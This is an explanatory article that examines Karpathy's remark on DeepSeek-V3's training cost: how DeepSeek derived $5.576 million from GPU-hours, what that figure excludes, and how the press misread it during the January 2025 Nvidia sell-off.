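# Andrej Karpathy's remark that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on "a joke of a budget"

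## What Karpathy wrote on 26 December 2024

On 26 December 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on the social network X that a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had trained a leading AI model on "a joke of a budget". The model was DeepSeek-V3, a large language model (LLM) of the kind that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Karpathy gave the budget as 2,048 graphics processors for two months, or $6 million. In January 2025, when a later DeepSeek model unsettled the US stock market, commentators repeated the sum as the cost of building a rival to ChatGPT. Karpathy's $6 million covers only the run that produced the released model. It excludes the other costs of developing that model, such as experiments, failed runs, data and staff, as well as the rest of the company's spending.

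Karpathy wrote about DeepSeek as an outsider with recent experience of how a leading laboratory trains its models. He was a founding member of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On his website he lists five years as director of AI at Tesla, from 2017 to 2022, and a second spell at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, where he built a team working on synthetic data and midtraining (a stage between a model's main training and its final tuning). He then made educational videos and, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026), started a company for AI and education. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he joined the Anthropic team that carries out the large training runs behind its Claude models. That job has no bearing on his 2024 post, though Claude was one of V3's competitors, but anything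 he writes about training costs now comes from a competitor's employee.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, was much less familiar. It belonged to High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund launched in 2015. High-Flyer funded the work, and DeepSeek had not sought outside investors, according to Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost*. Specialists had followed DeepSeek at least since its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, but hardly anyone else had. On 23 January 2025, VentureBeat's *Why everyone in AI is freaking out about DeepSeek* joked that until a few days earlier only "the nerdiest of nerds" had heard of the company.

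### The post, claim by claim

DeepSeek put the model's files online on 25 December with no documentation and published its technical report on the 26th, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* (2024). Karpathy posted his remark the same day the report came out.

It begins with DeepSeek "making it look easy" by releasing a "frontier-grade LLM" with open weights. A frontier model is one about as capable as the best available at the time. Open weights means a developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training (671 billion of them in V3), so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. deeplearning.ai's *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reported that DeepSeek attached a few restrictions, including on military uses and on generating false information. Open weights don't reveal how a developer made the model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion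 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Willison pointed out that it documented nothing about them beyond calling them "high-quality and diverse". Karpathy and everyone else could therefore test how good V3 was, but they had only DeepSeek's account of what it had cost.

The figures in Karpathy's brackets come from that account, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The industry measures training runs in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) working for one hour. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days' work for 2,048 GPUs, and priced them at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. Karpathy rounded both the time and the money up, so if anything his post makes the run look slightly more expensive than DeepSeek did.

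He also wrote "budget" where DeepSeek had written "training costs", and that change matters more. DeepSeek immediately said that its figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". An ablation experiment is a trial run that changes or removes one part of a design to see what that part contributes. Karpathy doesn't mention the exclusion in any of the passages of the post that Maginative, Willison and the news site The Decoder quoted. He does give the size of the cluster and the length of the run, from which a specialist would understand that he meant the cost of a single run. But in ordinary English a budget is the money for a whole project, and a reader who saw only the post had no reason to suspect that the $6 million left anything out.

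In the paragraph that Willison quoted, Karpathy wrote that a model this capable is "supposed to require" a cluster of closer to 16,000 GPUs. AINews' *DeepSeek v3* (2024) pointed out the same day that Meta had used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3 405B, the largest model it had released. Karpathy then added that the clusters "being brought up today are more around 100K GPUs". The first figure is what a model of V3's quality was thought to need, and the second is the size of the clusters that companies were building for future models. The Decoder's *Deepseek's latest open source language model competes with GPT-4.5* (2025), which first appeared the day after the post, combined the two and reported that Karpathy put the normal requirement at "somewhere between 16,000 and 100,000 GPUs". That range implies that DeepSeek could have used as little as a fiftieth of the usual hardware,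 rather than the eighth implied by Karpathy's own comparison.

Even an eighth of the chips does not mean an eighth of the cost, because a small cluster can do a large cluster's work by running for longer. Karpathy's last comparison is therefore in GPU-hours. Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million and V3 took 2.8 million, or "~11X less compute". Those hours were on different chips. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for sale in China under US export rules. GPU-hours are also only a rough measure of compute, which strictly means the number of arithmetic operations. Still, neither rounding nor the choice of chip explains a gap of that size. Karpathy was cautious about quality here, writing that V3 "looks to be a stronger model" than Meta's.

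Karpathy was more cautious in the rest of the post, where he made his high praise conditional on evidence that nobody yet had. He wrote that V3 would be a "highly impressive display of research and engineering under resource constraints" if it also passed "vibe checks", informal trials in which people who know other models well use the new one for a while and form an impression. His own "few quick tests" "went well so far", but the LLM arena rankings were still under way. He was referring to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

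Karpathy's other hedge was that developing frontier models would still take large clusters, as The Decoder reported. He took V3 to show that a laboratory has to avoid wasting the hardware it has, and that "there's still a lot to get through with both data and algorithms". A month later, according to *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025), he wrote that he would never bet against compute in the long run. People who repeated his remark dropped this hedge first. In *DeepSeek-V3*, a summary begun on the day of the post, the software company Weights & Biases relays Karpathy's figures accurately but says that they raise "questions about the necessity of massive GPU clusters", an inference Karpathy had considered and rejected.

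### Was V3 "frontier-grade"?

The price is remarkable only if the model was good, so a good deal hangs on this word. DeepSeek's own tests put V3 level with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions at graduate level. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also names the places where V3 fell short. It trailed both American models on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions in English (it beat them on the Chinese version), and on software engineering tasks it came slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Weights & Biases set some of the scores that DeepSeek published side by side:

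| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 88.5 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a passage of text | 91.6 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 90.2 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | Programming contests | 51.6 | 20.3 | 25.3 |
| Aider-Edit | Editing existing code | 79.7 | 84.2 | 63.9 |

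Karpathy was referring to Llama 3.1 405B when he wrote "Llama 3 405B". These numbers support his comparison, since V3 ties with the Llama model on MMLU and clearly beats it in mathematics and code.

Independent testers got scores close to those DeepSeek reported. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 87% on MMLU, 56% on GPQA and 85% on MATH-500, each a little under DeepSeek's figure. It gave V3 80 points out of 100 on its overall index, which tied V3 for sixth place with models such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Decoder noted that no other open model had scored as high. Willison reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that a preview of V3 solved 48.4% of the tasks on Aider Polyglot, a new and harder coding test. This put it in second place, behind OpenAI's o1 and ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

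People who used the model were less sure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their verdicts in *DeepSeek v3* and concluded that V3 was plausibly as good as GPT-4o but not as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One programmer, Taelin, had asked both V3 and Sonnet for code to help him follow a colleague's program. Sonnet failed and V3 got it right at the first attempt, though after more trials he judged Sonnet smarter, "but not by much". Another user ran what he too called vibe checks and found that V3 struggled with nuance over a long conversation. A third ran a private test of 10,000 short prompts that checks whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding certain words. V3 scored 51.7%, GPT-4o 52% and Sonnet 64.9%.

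V3's worst fault was repetition. Several users saw it fall into endless loops, and it came only 22nd on AidanBench, which rewards a model for giving many different answers that still make sense. One of the users whom Mowshowitz quoted objected that AidanBench combines several qualities into a single number, so a repetitive model scores badly however well it follows instructions. Mowshowitz answered that V3 was poor at what the test measures. He added that the same habit might raise V3's scores on ordinary benchmarks, where a model needs one right answer and gets no credit for variety. If he was right, the scores in the table overstate how useful the model was in practice.

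Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that he had used V3 for his everyday questions for a week. He found it very capable but did not expect to keep using it. He suspected that DeepSeek had put too little into the last stage of training, which shapes how a model presents its answers. By then, Arena votes had placed V3 in the top ten, above Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1. V3 had therefore met the Arena half of Karpathy's condition. Opinion on the vibe checks stayed divided, and most of the doubters were comparing V3 with Sonnet.

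The strongest model OpenAI offered in December 2024 was o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek claimed the best mathematics results only among models that do not work this way, although V3 did beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, on MATH-500. On 20 December, six days before Karpathy's post, OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3. It raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 25%, according to AINews' *o3 solves AIME, GPQA, Codeforces, makes 11 years of progress in ARC-AGI* (2024).

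"Frontier-grade" is a fair description of V3 if it is compared only with models that answer straight away, as DeepSeek did, but generous if reasoning models are included. Mowshowitz praised V3 at length but would not have used the word, since he also wrote that China lacked "top-level large frontier models". These results all date from 2024. DeepSeek has since replaced V3 with V3.2 and then with the V4 series, which Willison (2026) described as "almost on the frontier".

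## How the DeepSeek-V3 report reached $5.576 million, and what it left out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* includes a table that splits DeepSeek's GPU-hours by stage of training and prices them at an assumed rental rate. Nearly all the GPU-hours went to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in text. DeepSeek's cluster needed 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens, or 2,664,000 for all 14.8 trillion. Context extension, which trains the model to handle much longer inputs, added 119,000. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and answer helpfully, added 5,000.

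| Stage | GPU-hours | Days on 2,048 GPUs | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54.2 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | 2.4 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 | $5.576 million |

The pre-training figure is exactly 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens times 14.8 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek seems to have calculated it from the cluster's normal speed rather than from logged hours. If so, it leaves out any hours lost to broken hardware. There may have been few of these, since DeepSeek wrote that it never had to restart the run from an earlier saved state.

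### Where the saving came from

At the same $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model Karpathy chose for comparison, would have cost about $62 million for its 30.8 million GPU-hours. The gap comes from the number of hours, not the hourly price. V3 needed far fewer, mostly because of one design decision.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Most layers have one shared expert that every token uses and 256 others, of which each token uses eight. The research institute Epoch AI calculated that these groups of 256 hold 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Because a token uses only one in 32 of those 653 billion, it uses just 37 billion parameters in total, called its active parameters. Llama is a dense model, so every token uses all 405 billion of its parameters.

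A common rule of thumb turns this into an amount of computation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training compute is measured in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For each token, every parameter in use takes two operations to run the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Llama's budget as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which by the same calculation corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

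| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama divided by V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours (V3: pre-training only) | 2.66 million | 30.8 million | 11.6 |
| FLOP per GPU per second | 343 trillion | 343 trillion | 1.0 |

Surprisingly, the last line shows that DeepSeek got no more computation per hour from an H800 than Meta got from an H100. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a twelfth as much computation as training Meta's model, almost entirely because DeepSeek-V3 has fewer active parameters.

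The rule is rough because it ignores attention, the part of a model that compares each token with the ones before it, and attention makes up a larger share of V3's computation than of Llama's. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers, gives fuller counts. It puts V3 at 250 billion operations per token, where the rule gives 222 billion, and Llama at 2,448 billion, where the rule gives 2,430 billion. On those counts, the gap in compute shrinks to a little over tenfold, and DeepSeek did about 12% more computation per GPU-hour than Meta. That lead may not be real, because Meta's hours seem to include a good deal of lost time that DeepSeek's total may leave out. Meta measured 380 to 430 trillion operations per second on each GPU during training, but the average over its 30.8 million GPU-hours is about 343 trillion.

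The rule also doesn't measure how well a trained model performs, so the count of active parameters explains why V3 was cheap to train but not why it was good. Epoch AI pointed out that Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model, took about twice V3's compute and did significantly worse on benchmarks. It attributed V3's advantage to better algorithms and possibly better data.

### Keeping the chips busy

Matching Meta's hourly output was still hard, because a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on fast links between chips, and the H800's links are slower than the H100's. The experts sit on different GPUs, so each token's data has to travel between chips in layer after layer. Inside a server of eight GPUs, the data moves over Nvidia's NVLink connections, which run at 400 gigabytes per second on the H800 and 900 on the H100. Between servers, it moves over InfiniBand, a slower network.

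Epoch AI estimated that if DeepSeek had done nothing about this, sending every token to its eight experts over InfiniBand would alone have taken 11 days of the run. The results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model's weights, requires similar transfers. Altogether, the transfers could easily have taken more than 55 days, longer than pre-training itself.

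To reduce communication delays, DeepSeek first limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token then crosses InfiniBand only once for each server, and NVLink, which is about four times as fast, passes it to the right GPUs inside. A scheduling method called DualPipe hides much of the remaining delay by having a GPU compute on one small batch of data while another is in transit. DeepSeek also wrote its own communication code and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (15%) to run it. Those units do none of the model's arithmetic, but without them the others would spend much more time waiting for data.

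The other large gain came from FP8, a format that stores a number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. Numbers in FP8 take half the memory and half the time to send, and the chip can multiply them about twice as fast. But 8 bits can represent very few distinct values, so rounding error is a danger. To limit it, DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale, added up intermediate results in a more precise format and kept a master copy of the parameters at higher precision. In trials on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects that only part of the training used 8 bits, so FP8 made DeepSeek's training less than twice as fast.

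Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thought these choices made sense only for a company limited to the H800. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Thompson argued that with H100s DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and done much less of this work. The methods kept slow links from cancelling out the elevenfold saving, but they did not produce it.

V3's training also ran far below the chips' full speed. Epoch AI estimated that it used 23% of what an H800 can do in 8-bit arithmetic, assuming the slower of the chip's two versions. Zhao and colleagues describe the faster one, which lowers the share to about 17%. Epoch AI thought the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive.

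### Are 2.8 million GPU-hours plausible?

Not everyone believed the number. In *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, written while Nvidia's shares were falling in January 2025, The Next Platform was "very skeptical" that such a small cluster had trained V3 from scratch. It accepted that DeepSeek's optimisations were clever but doubted that they could add up to a tenfold hardware saving, and it wanted another company to repeat the run.

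It was a mistake to look for a factor of ten in the optimisations. The article mentions V3's 37 billion active parameters but doesn't work out how much computation they imply. The site also suspected that DeepSeek had only 100-gigabit InfiniBand. At that speed, Epoch AI's 11 days of data transfer would become 45, and scepticism would have been reasonable. Zhao and colleagues later gave the speed as 400 gigabits per second.

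Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (November 2025), the computer scientist William Press made a separate check using general formulas. He predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and he called the agreement with DeepSeek's 2.8 million "remarkably good". The agreement is closer than his method justifies, because he counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, where chip makers count two, and he assumes that most of the training used inputs of 32,000 tokens, although DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on inputs of about 4,000. His result supports only the rough size of DeepSeek's figure.

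The most detailed evidence comes from DeepSeek itself. In a comparison of two ways of wiring the cluster, Zhao and colleagues reported that it processed 272.8 billion tokens a day in training on 2,048 GPUs. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the cost table. Each GPU did 385 trillion operations per second by the stricter of two counting methods, within the range Meta reported for Llama. The cluster's network design had room for 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues wrote that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number at just over 2,000.

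The reported speed is ordinary for the industry, and at that speed a model with 37 billion active parameters needs roughly the time that DeepSeek reported. Anyone who thinks the true number was much higher has to explain what the extra hours were for. Still, this isn't independent confirmation, and only DeepSeek's logs could show how many hours it really used.

### What the sum leaves out

The $5.576 million covers only the final training run. It excludes the cost of prior research and ablation experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data". The full development cost was higher, but DeepSeek did not disclose by how much.

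Some of the excluded experiments were large. The bigger of the two FP8 trials used a model about the size of DeepSeek-V2, which takes 155 billion operations per token. If the cluster ran as efficiently on that model as on V3, training it would cost about $220,000 per trillion tokens. An ablation needs at least two runs, one with the change and one without. V2 arguably counts as prior research as well, since DeepSeek first tested the main parts of V3's design there.

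Lambert guessed that experiments for pre-training used two to four times the compute that DeepSeek reported, which at $2 an hour means another $11 million to $22 million. He based this on the normal practice of AI laboratories, which test ideas in thousands of small runs before a large one. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a method for Tülu 3, and an account like DeepSeek's would include only one of those runs. Small runs can use very little compute, though. The largest of the experiments that Meta used to choose Llama's size took 10²² FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the compute for the final run. DeepSeek also had good reason to limit its experiments, because it had few chips.

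The table also omits costs that DeepSeek's sentence does not mention, including staff pay. Lambert counted 139 technical authors and thought their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year, nearly twice the cost of the run. DeepSeek credited data annotators in an appendix but gave no cost for their work or for collecting and filtering 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

The 5,000 GPU-hours that the table gives for post-training also omit the cost of developing V3's teacher, a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. During post-training, V3 learned from examples of reasoning that the teacher had generated, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek built the R1 that it released on 20 January 2025 on V3's base model, so the teacher must have been an earlier model in the series. Lambert took it to be R1-Lite.

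The Next Platform asked how much V3 gained from this arrangement. DeepSeek's report partly answers the question. The same kind of distillation raised an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, from 74.6 to 83.2 on the MATH-500 mathematics test. That is a large gain, and the $5.576 million does not include the cost of the model that provided it.

### A rental price for DeepSeek's own cluster

DeepSeek used a rental price, but it was probably not renting. In the first version of the report, it wrote that it had trained V3 on "our own cluster"; the later version has only "our cluster". Lambert quoted the first wording but still said that nobody knew whether DeepSeek owned its GPUs. Other evidence suggests that it did. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had stockpiled H800s before the US banned their export to China in 2023. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Edge* listed running its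 own data centre among the company's advantages.

The $2 an hour is a notional rental price that an owner doesn't actually pay. DeepSeek had to buy the chips before it could train anything. Lambert puts the market price of an H100 at $30,000. At that price, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million, and the network costs that Zhao and colleagues estimate would add roughly $9 million.

The full $70 million shouldn't be charged to V3 either, because DeepSeek still had the cluster after the 57 days. Spread over four years of continuous use, the hardware costs about $1 per GPU-hour. Press assumed $10,000 per GPU per year, or $1.14 an hour, and thought full operating costs might add 50% to 100%, for a total of $1.70 to $2.30. So $2 is a fair price if the cluster is always busy, but idle time raises the cost of each hour used. According to SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer and DeepSeek also shared their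 GPUs and used them for trading, serving users, research and training, so V3's share of the cost depends partly on how the companies divide it.

The GPU-hour count is much more reliable than the hourly price. The Next Platform had "no idea" whether $2 per GPU-hour was the going rate in China. The same training run would cost $2.8 million at $1 an hour and $11.2 million at $4.

DeepSeek stated what its dollar figure excludes in only one sentence, in the introduction. The abstract and conclusion omit the exclusion and give 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's "full training", but no dollar figure. Thompson thought DeepSeek had made clear that it was pricing only the final run. The sentence is hard to misread, but a reader could easily miss it. Lambert first wrote that "the cited numbers are not yet true" and, after a reader raised the point, added a note that DeepSeek had stated the limits itself.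 He also called it "deceptive" to price a model by the market rate for its final run. That is too harsh on DeepSeek, which stated the exclusion immediately after the dollar figure.

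## How the figure became "a ChatGPT rival built for $6 million"

DeepSeek's figure was public for 32 days before the stock market sell-off that made it famous. At first, specialists repeated it more or less correctly. On 26 December 2024 Willison cited the $5,576,000 from DeepSeek's report and concluded that it was now possible to train a "frontier-class model", at least by 2024 standards, for less than $6 million. He then quoted Karpathy's comparison with Llama, but not the sentence about the budget. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, posted the same day that V3 matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tenth of the compute. The lesson he drew, which Maginative reprinted, was that the Chinese "work while America rests".

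Around the turn of the year, Mowshowitz titled his review of V3 *The Six Million Dollar Model*. He had read the technical report and thought its price of $2 per GPU hour was, if anything, too high. He called the total fair "if you exclude non-compute costs, which is standard". That condition is incomplete, because the total also excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which used compute.

The number soon reached a wider public. In the first days of January, Jiang and Perez (2025) reported it as US$5.58 million in *Meet DeepSeek*, an article in the South China Morning Post. CNBC had already reported that V3 beat GPT-4o at a fraction of the cost, though Mowshowitz thought the channel had been "a bit hoodwinked" about the model's quality. The figure was therefore available to investors before R1 was released.

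DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. The company claimed that R1 performed as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost 20 to 50 times less to use, depending on the task. Anyone could try the model in DeepSeek's free app. By 25 January, people had downloaded the app 1.6 million times, and it ranked first in the iPhone app stores of the United States and five other countries, according to Bloomberg's *What is China's DeepSeek* (Rai and Purnell, 2025).

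On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, reporting for Reuters, put the loss in market value at $592.7 billion, while Rai and Purnell put it at $589 billion. Either figure is the largest one-day loss by any company in Wall Street history. The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* noted that the loss was more than double the record Nvidia had set the previous September. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 3.1%. Meta, which buys Nvidia's chips, opened lower but closed higher.

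Commentators differed on how much of this was due to the $6 million. Metz, in *What to Know About DeepSeek and How It Is Upending A.I.*, a New York Times explainer, attributed the alarm to a powerful model made "with far less money than many A.I. experts thought possible". In Stratechery, Ben Thompson listed first the shock that China had caught up, then V3's low training cost and the low price of using DeepSeek's models, and finally the fact that DeepSeek had managed it despite the US chip ban. The timing supports his account, because the training cost had been public for a month by 27 January, whereas R1 and the app's popularity were new.

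### The part the quotation played

Karpathy's words circulated mostly in the trade press, and mostly in December. The data-science site Analytics Vidhya published Singh's (2024) *Andrej Karpathy Praises DeepSeek V3’s Frontier LLM, Trained on a $6M Budget*. Maginative and The Decoder both quoted the "joke of a budget" line. Weights & Biases' *DeepSeek V3 Training 671 Billion Parameters with a 6 Million dollar Budget* seems to take the cost from the post alone. Its author complains that nobody had mentioned the type of GPU, which Karpathy's post omits but DeepSeek's report gives. All of these articles were written for people who already followed AI.

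In January, journalists writing for general readers attributed the figure to DeepSeek. A New York Times article, which The Star ran on 24 January as *How Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is competing with Silicon Valley giants* (2025), credited it to "the Chinese engineers". A Reuters explainer, which Cyprus Mail ran the day after the crash as *What is DeepSeek and why American AI firms are running scared* (2025), cited the research paper. Neither article mentions Karpathy. Rai and Purnell do not mention him either, nor does McKenna (2025) in the Fortune article *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. Jiang and Perez cited praise from Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, who had called DeepSeek the year's "biggest dark horse".

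Some of this coverage faintly resembles Karpathy's post. Like Karpathy, The New York Times compared DeepSeek's 2,000 chips with the 16,000 that leading companies use, but Meta had published the larger number itself. Reuters and McKenna both wrote of a "shoestring" budget, which is a stock phrase. Some of these reporters may have seen the post and then checked it against the report. Still, the evidence supports only a modest role for Karpathy. He helped make V3 known among people who follow AI, but nothing connects his post to the fall in Nvidia's shares.

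In March 2025, after the panic was over, the business magazine Fortune (2025) did quote "a joke of a budget" and correctly applied it to the final training run of V3, R1's predecessor.

### How the meaning changed

The figure itself hardly changed between December and the end of January, but journalists used it to mean several different things.

DeepSeek's figures covered only V3's final training run, but CNBC presented them as the time and cost of the whole project. CNBC Africa's *How China’s New AI Model DeepSeek Is Threatening U.S. Dominance* says DeepSeek claimed that V3 "took only two months and less than $6 million to build". The New York Times also wrote "build", but it limited the sum to "raw computing power", which is much closer to what DeepSeek reported.

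Maginative treated a notional rental price as money spent when it wrote that DeepSeek "spent just $5.57 million". DeepSeek probably owned the chips, so it is unlikely that anyone paid that amount. The difference matters for judging who else could do the same. Chris Nicholson, an investor quoted by the New York Times, said that far more companies have $6 million to spend than have $100 million or $1 billion. That is true, but $6 million would be enough only for a company that could rent the GPUs and already knew exactly what to train.

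After 20 January, writers began to give V3's cost as R1's. McKenna wrote that DeepSeek "says it made its new R1 model in two months for under $6 million". DeepSeek had published that figure for V3, 25 days before it released R1. GZERO Media's *What DeepSeek means for the US China AI war* also gives $6 million as the computing cost of R1. It cites the New York Times for the comparison with Meta, but the New York Times had been writing about V3. R1 starts from V3's base model, so its full cost includes V3's pre-training and the reasoning training that followed. DeepSeek had not yet said what the reasoning training cost.

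The last change had the most money at stake. Rai and Purnell wrote that DeepSeek's efficiency "puts into question the need for vast expenditures of capital" on Nvidia's chips, and on 27 January many investors sold as if the question were settled. V3 showed how little compute a developer needed to reach the level of GPT-4o, but not what the same methods could achieve with ten times as much. The Decoder had warned on 27 December that data centres were not about to disappear, because the industry was moving towards models that do more computing while they answer. R1 is a model of that kind, and Thompson made the same argument on the day of the crash. He also quoted Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who expected cheaper AI to increase total use. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's success proved the need for more of its chips. Both Nadella and Nvidia had an interest in calming the market.

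Karpathy, who had less at stake, took a similar view. His January post on R1 and deep learning's demand for compute was consistent with his December remarks on large clusters. Anyone who cited him to argue against such clusters had to ignore both the post and the remarks.

Writers also compared the figure with larger and larger sums. The Washington Examiner's *Chinese AI company DeepSeek has US spooked as powerful new competitor* (2025), published on the day of the crash, compared it with the "billions" OpenAI had spent on ChatGPT in 2024, and Reuters with the $250 billion that analysts expected large US cloud companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025.

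| What the writer compared with DeepSeek's figure | Writer | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B | Karpathy | 11 times |
| What Meta spent building "its latest AI technology" | The Star | about 10 times |
| Reported cost of creating OpenAI's o1 | McKenna | 20 to 33 times |
| Meta's reported investment in Llama 3, over $500 million | Maginative | at least 90 times |
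| OpenAI's spending on ChatGPT in 2024 | Washington Examiner | hundreds of times |
| One year of AI infrastructure for US cloud companies | Cyprus Mail | about 40,000 times |

Only the first two rows compare one training run with another. The New York Times' "10 times" implies about $60 million for Meta, close to the $62 million that Llama's GPU-hours would cost at DeepSeek's rental rate. The later rows still count a single run for DeepSeek, but on the American side they include hardware, research and eventually a whole industry's investment.

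### The corrections

By the last week of January, the sum had come to stand for cheapness. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, joked on X that DeepSeek had achieved its results with "$47 and a refurbished Chromebook". Corrections were already appearing. On the 27th, Thompson quoted the whole passage in which DeepSeek says what the figure leaves out, and told his readers that "you can't replicate DeepSeek the company for $5.576 million".

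Gavin Baker, who runs the hedge fund Atreides Management, quoted the exclusions on X that day and added, "Other than that Mrs. Lincoln, how was the play?" He wrote that a laboratory could train a model of R1's quality in a $6 million run if it had already spent hundreds of millions on research. Baker was right that the figure left out earlier research, but he mistakenly treated it as a figure for R1. McKenna's article contains both the claim that DeepSeek made R1 for under $6 million and, further down, Baker's objection to it.

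The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that V3 did not "cost $5m" and that the figure was almost surely DeepSeek's marginal cost, the extra cost of one more run. He said it left out the staff and the fixed cost of building a cluster. He was right about the staff but only partly right about the cluster, because a rental price of $2 an hour includes a share of what the hardware cost. Ball also rejected the conclusion that compute no longer mattered. Mowshowitz agreed with him on both points. He believed that DeepSeek had done the run for about $5.5 million and that the full cost was orders of magnitude higher, but he still found the achievement impressive.

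Reuters published the most thorough correction in the general press, an explainer stating that the sum covered only chip use in the final run. Executives at two leading AI laboratories told its reporters that a training run is "the tip of the iceberg", and that working out how to design one can cost far more than the run itself. The executives worked for DeepSeek's competitors, but they were describing their own normal practice, and Nathan Lambert had said much the same in Interconnects. The brokerage Bernstein added that nobody outside DeepSeek knew the total for V3 and that DeepSeek had not disclosed a training cost for R1.

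### The claim that DeepSeek had lied

Other critics thought the figure was false, not just misread. On 23 January Wang told CNBC that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not talk about because US export controls forbade their sale to China. Reuters noted that he gave no evidence. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla called the whole thing economic warfare by the Chinese Communist Party, also without giving evidence.

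Thompson guessed that Wang's number came from a November 2024 post by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. Patel wrote that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs", in reply to people who thought it had only the 10,000 older A100 chips that High-Flyer had announced in 2022. Hopper is Nvidia's generation of chips that includes both the H100 and the H800. If Thompson's guess is right, Wang turned a statement about how many chips DeepSeek had into an accusation that it had broken the export rules.

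Even if DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, that would not make the $5.576 million figure false. Owning that many chips would add to the company's total spending, but the price of a training run depends on the GPU-hours used, and a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. Wang's claim about the chips is also consistent with his statement in December that V3 took a tenth of the usual compute.

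Like Epoch AI and Press, Thompson calculated from V3's design that 2.8 million H800 hours were enough to train it. He concluded that the burden of proof was on the doubters, though such calculations can't rule out that DeepSeek used more hours.

Mowshowitz thought that DeepSeek had a motive to understate its costs and that its American rivals had a motive to disbelieve it. He accepted the figure for the training run in the absence of better evidence against it, which neither Wang nor Musk had provided.

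### Errors that outlasted the panic

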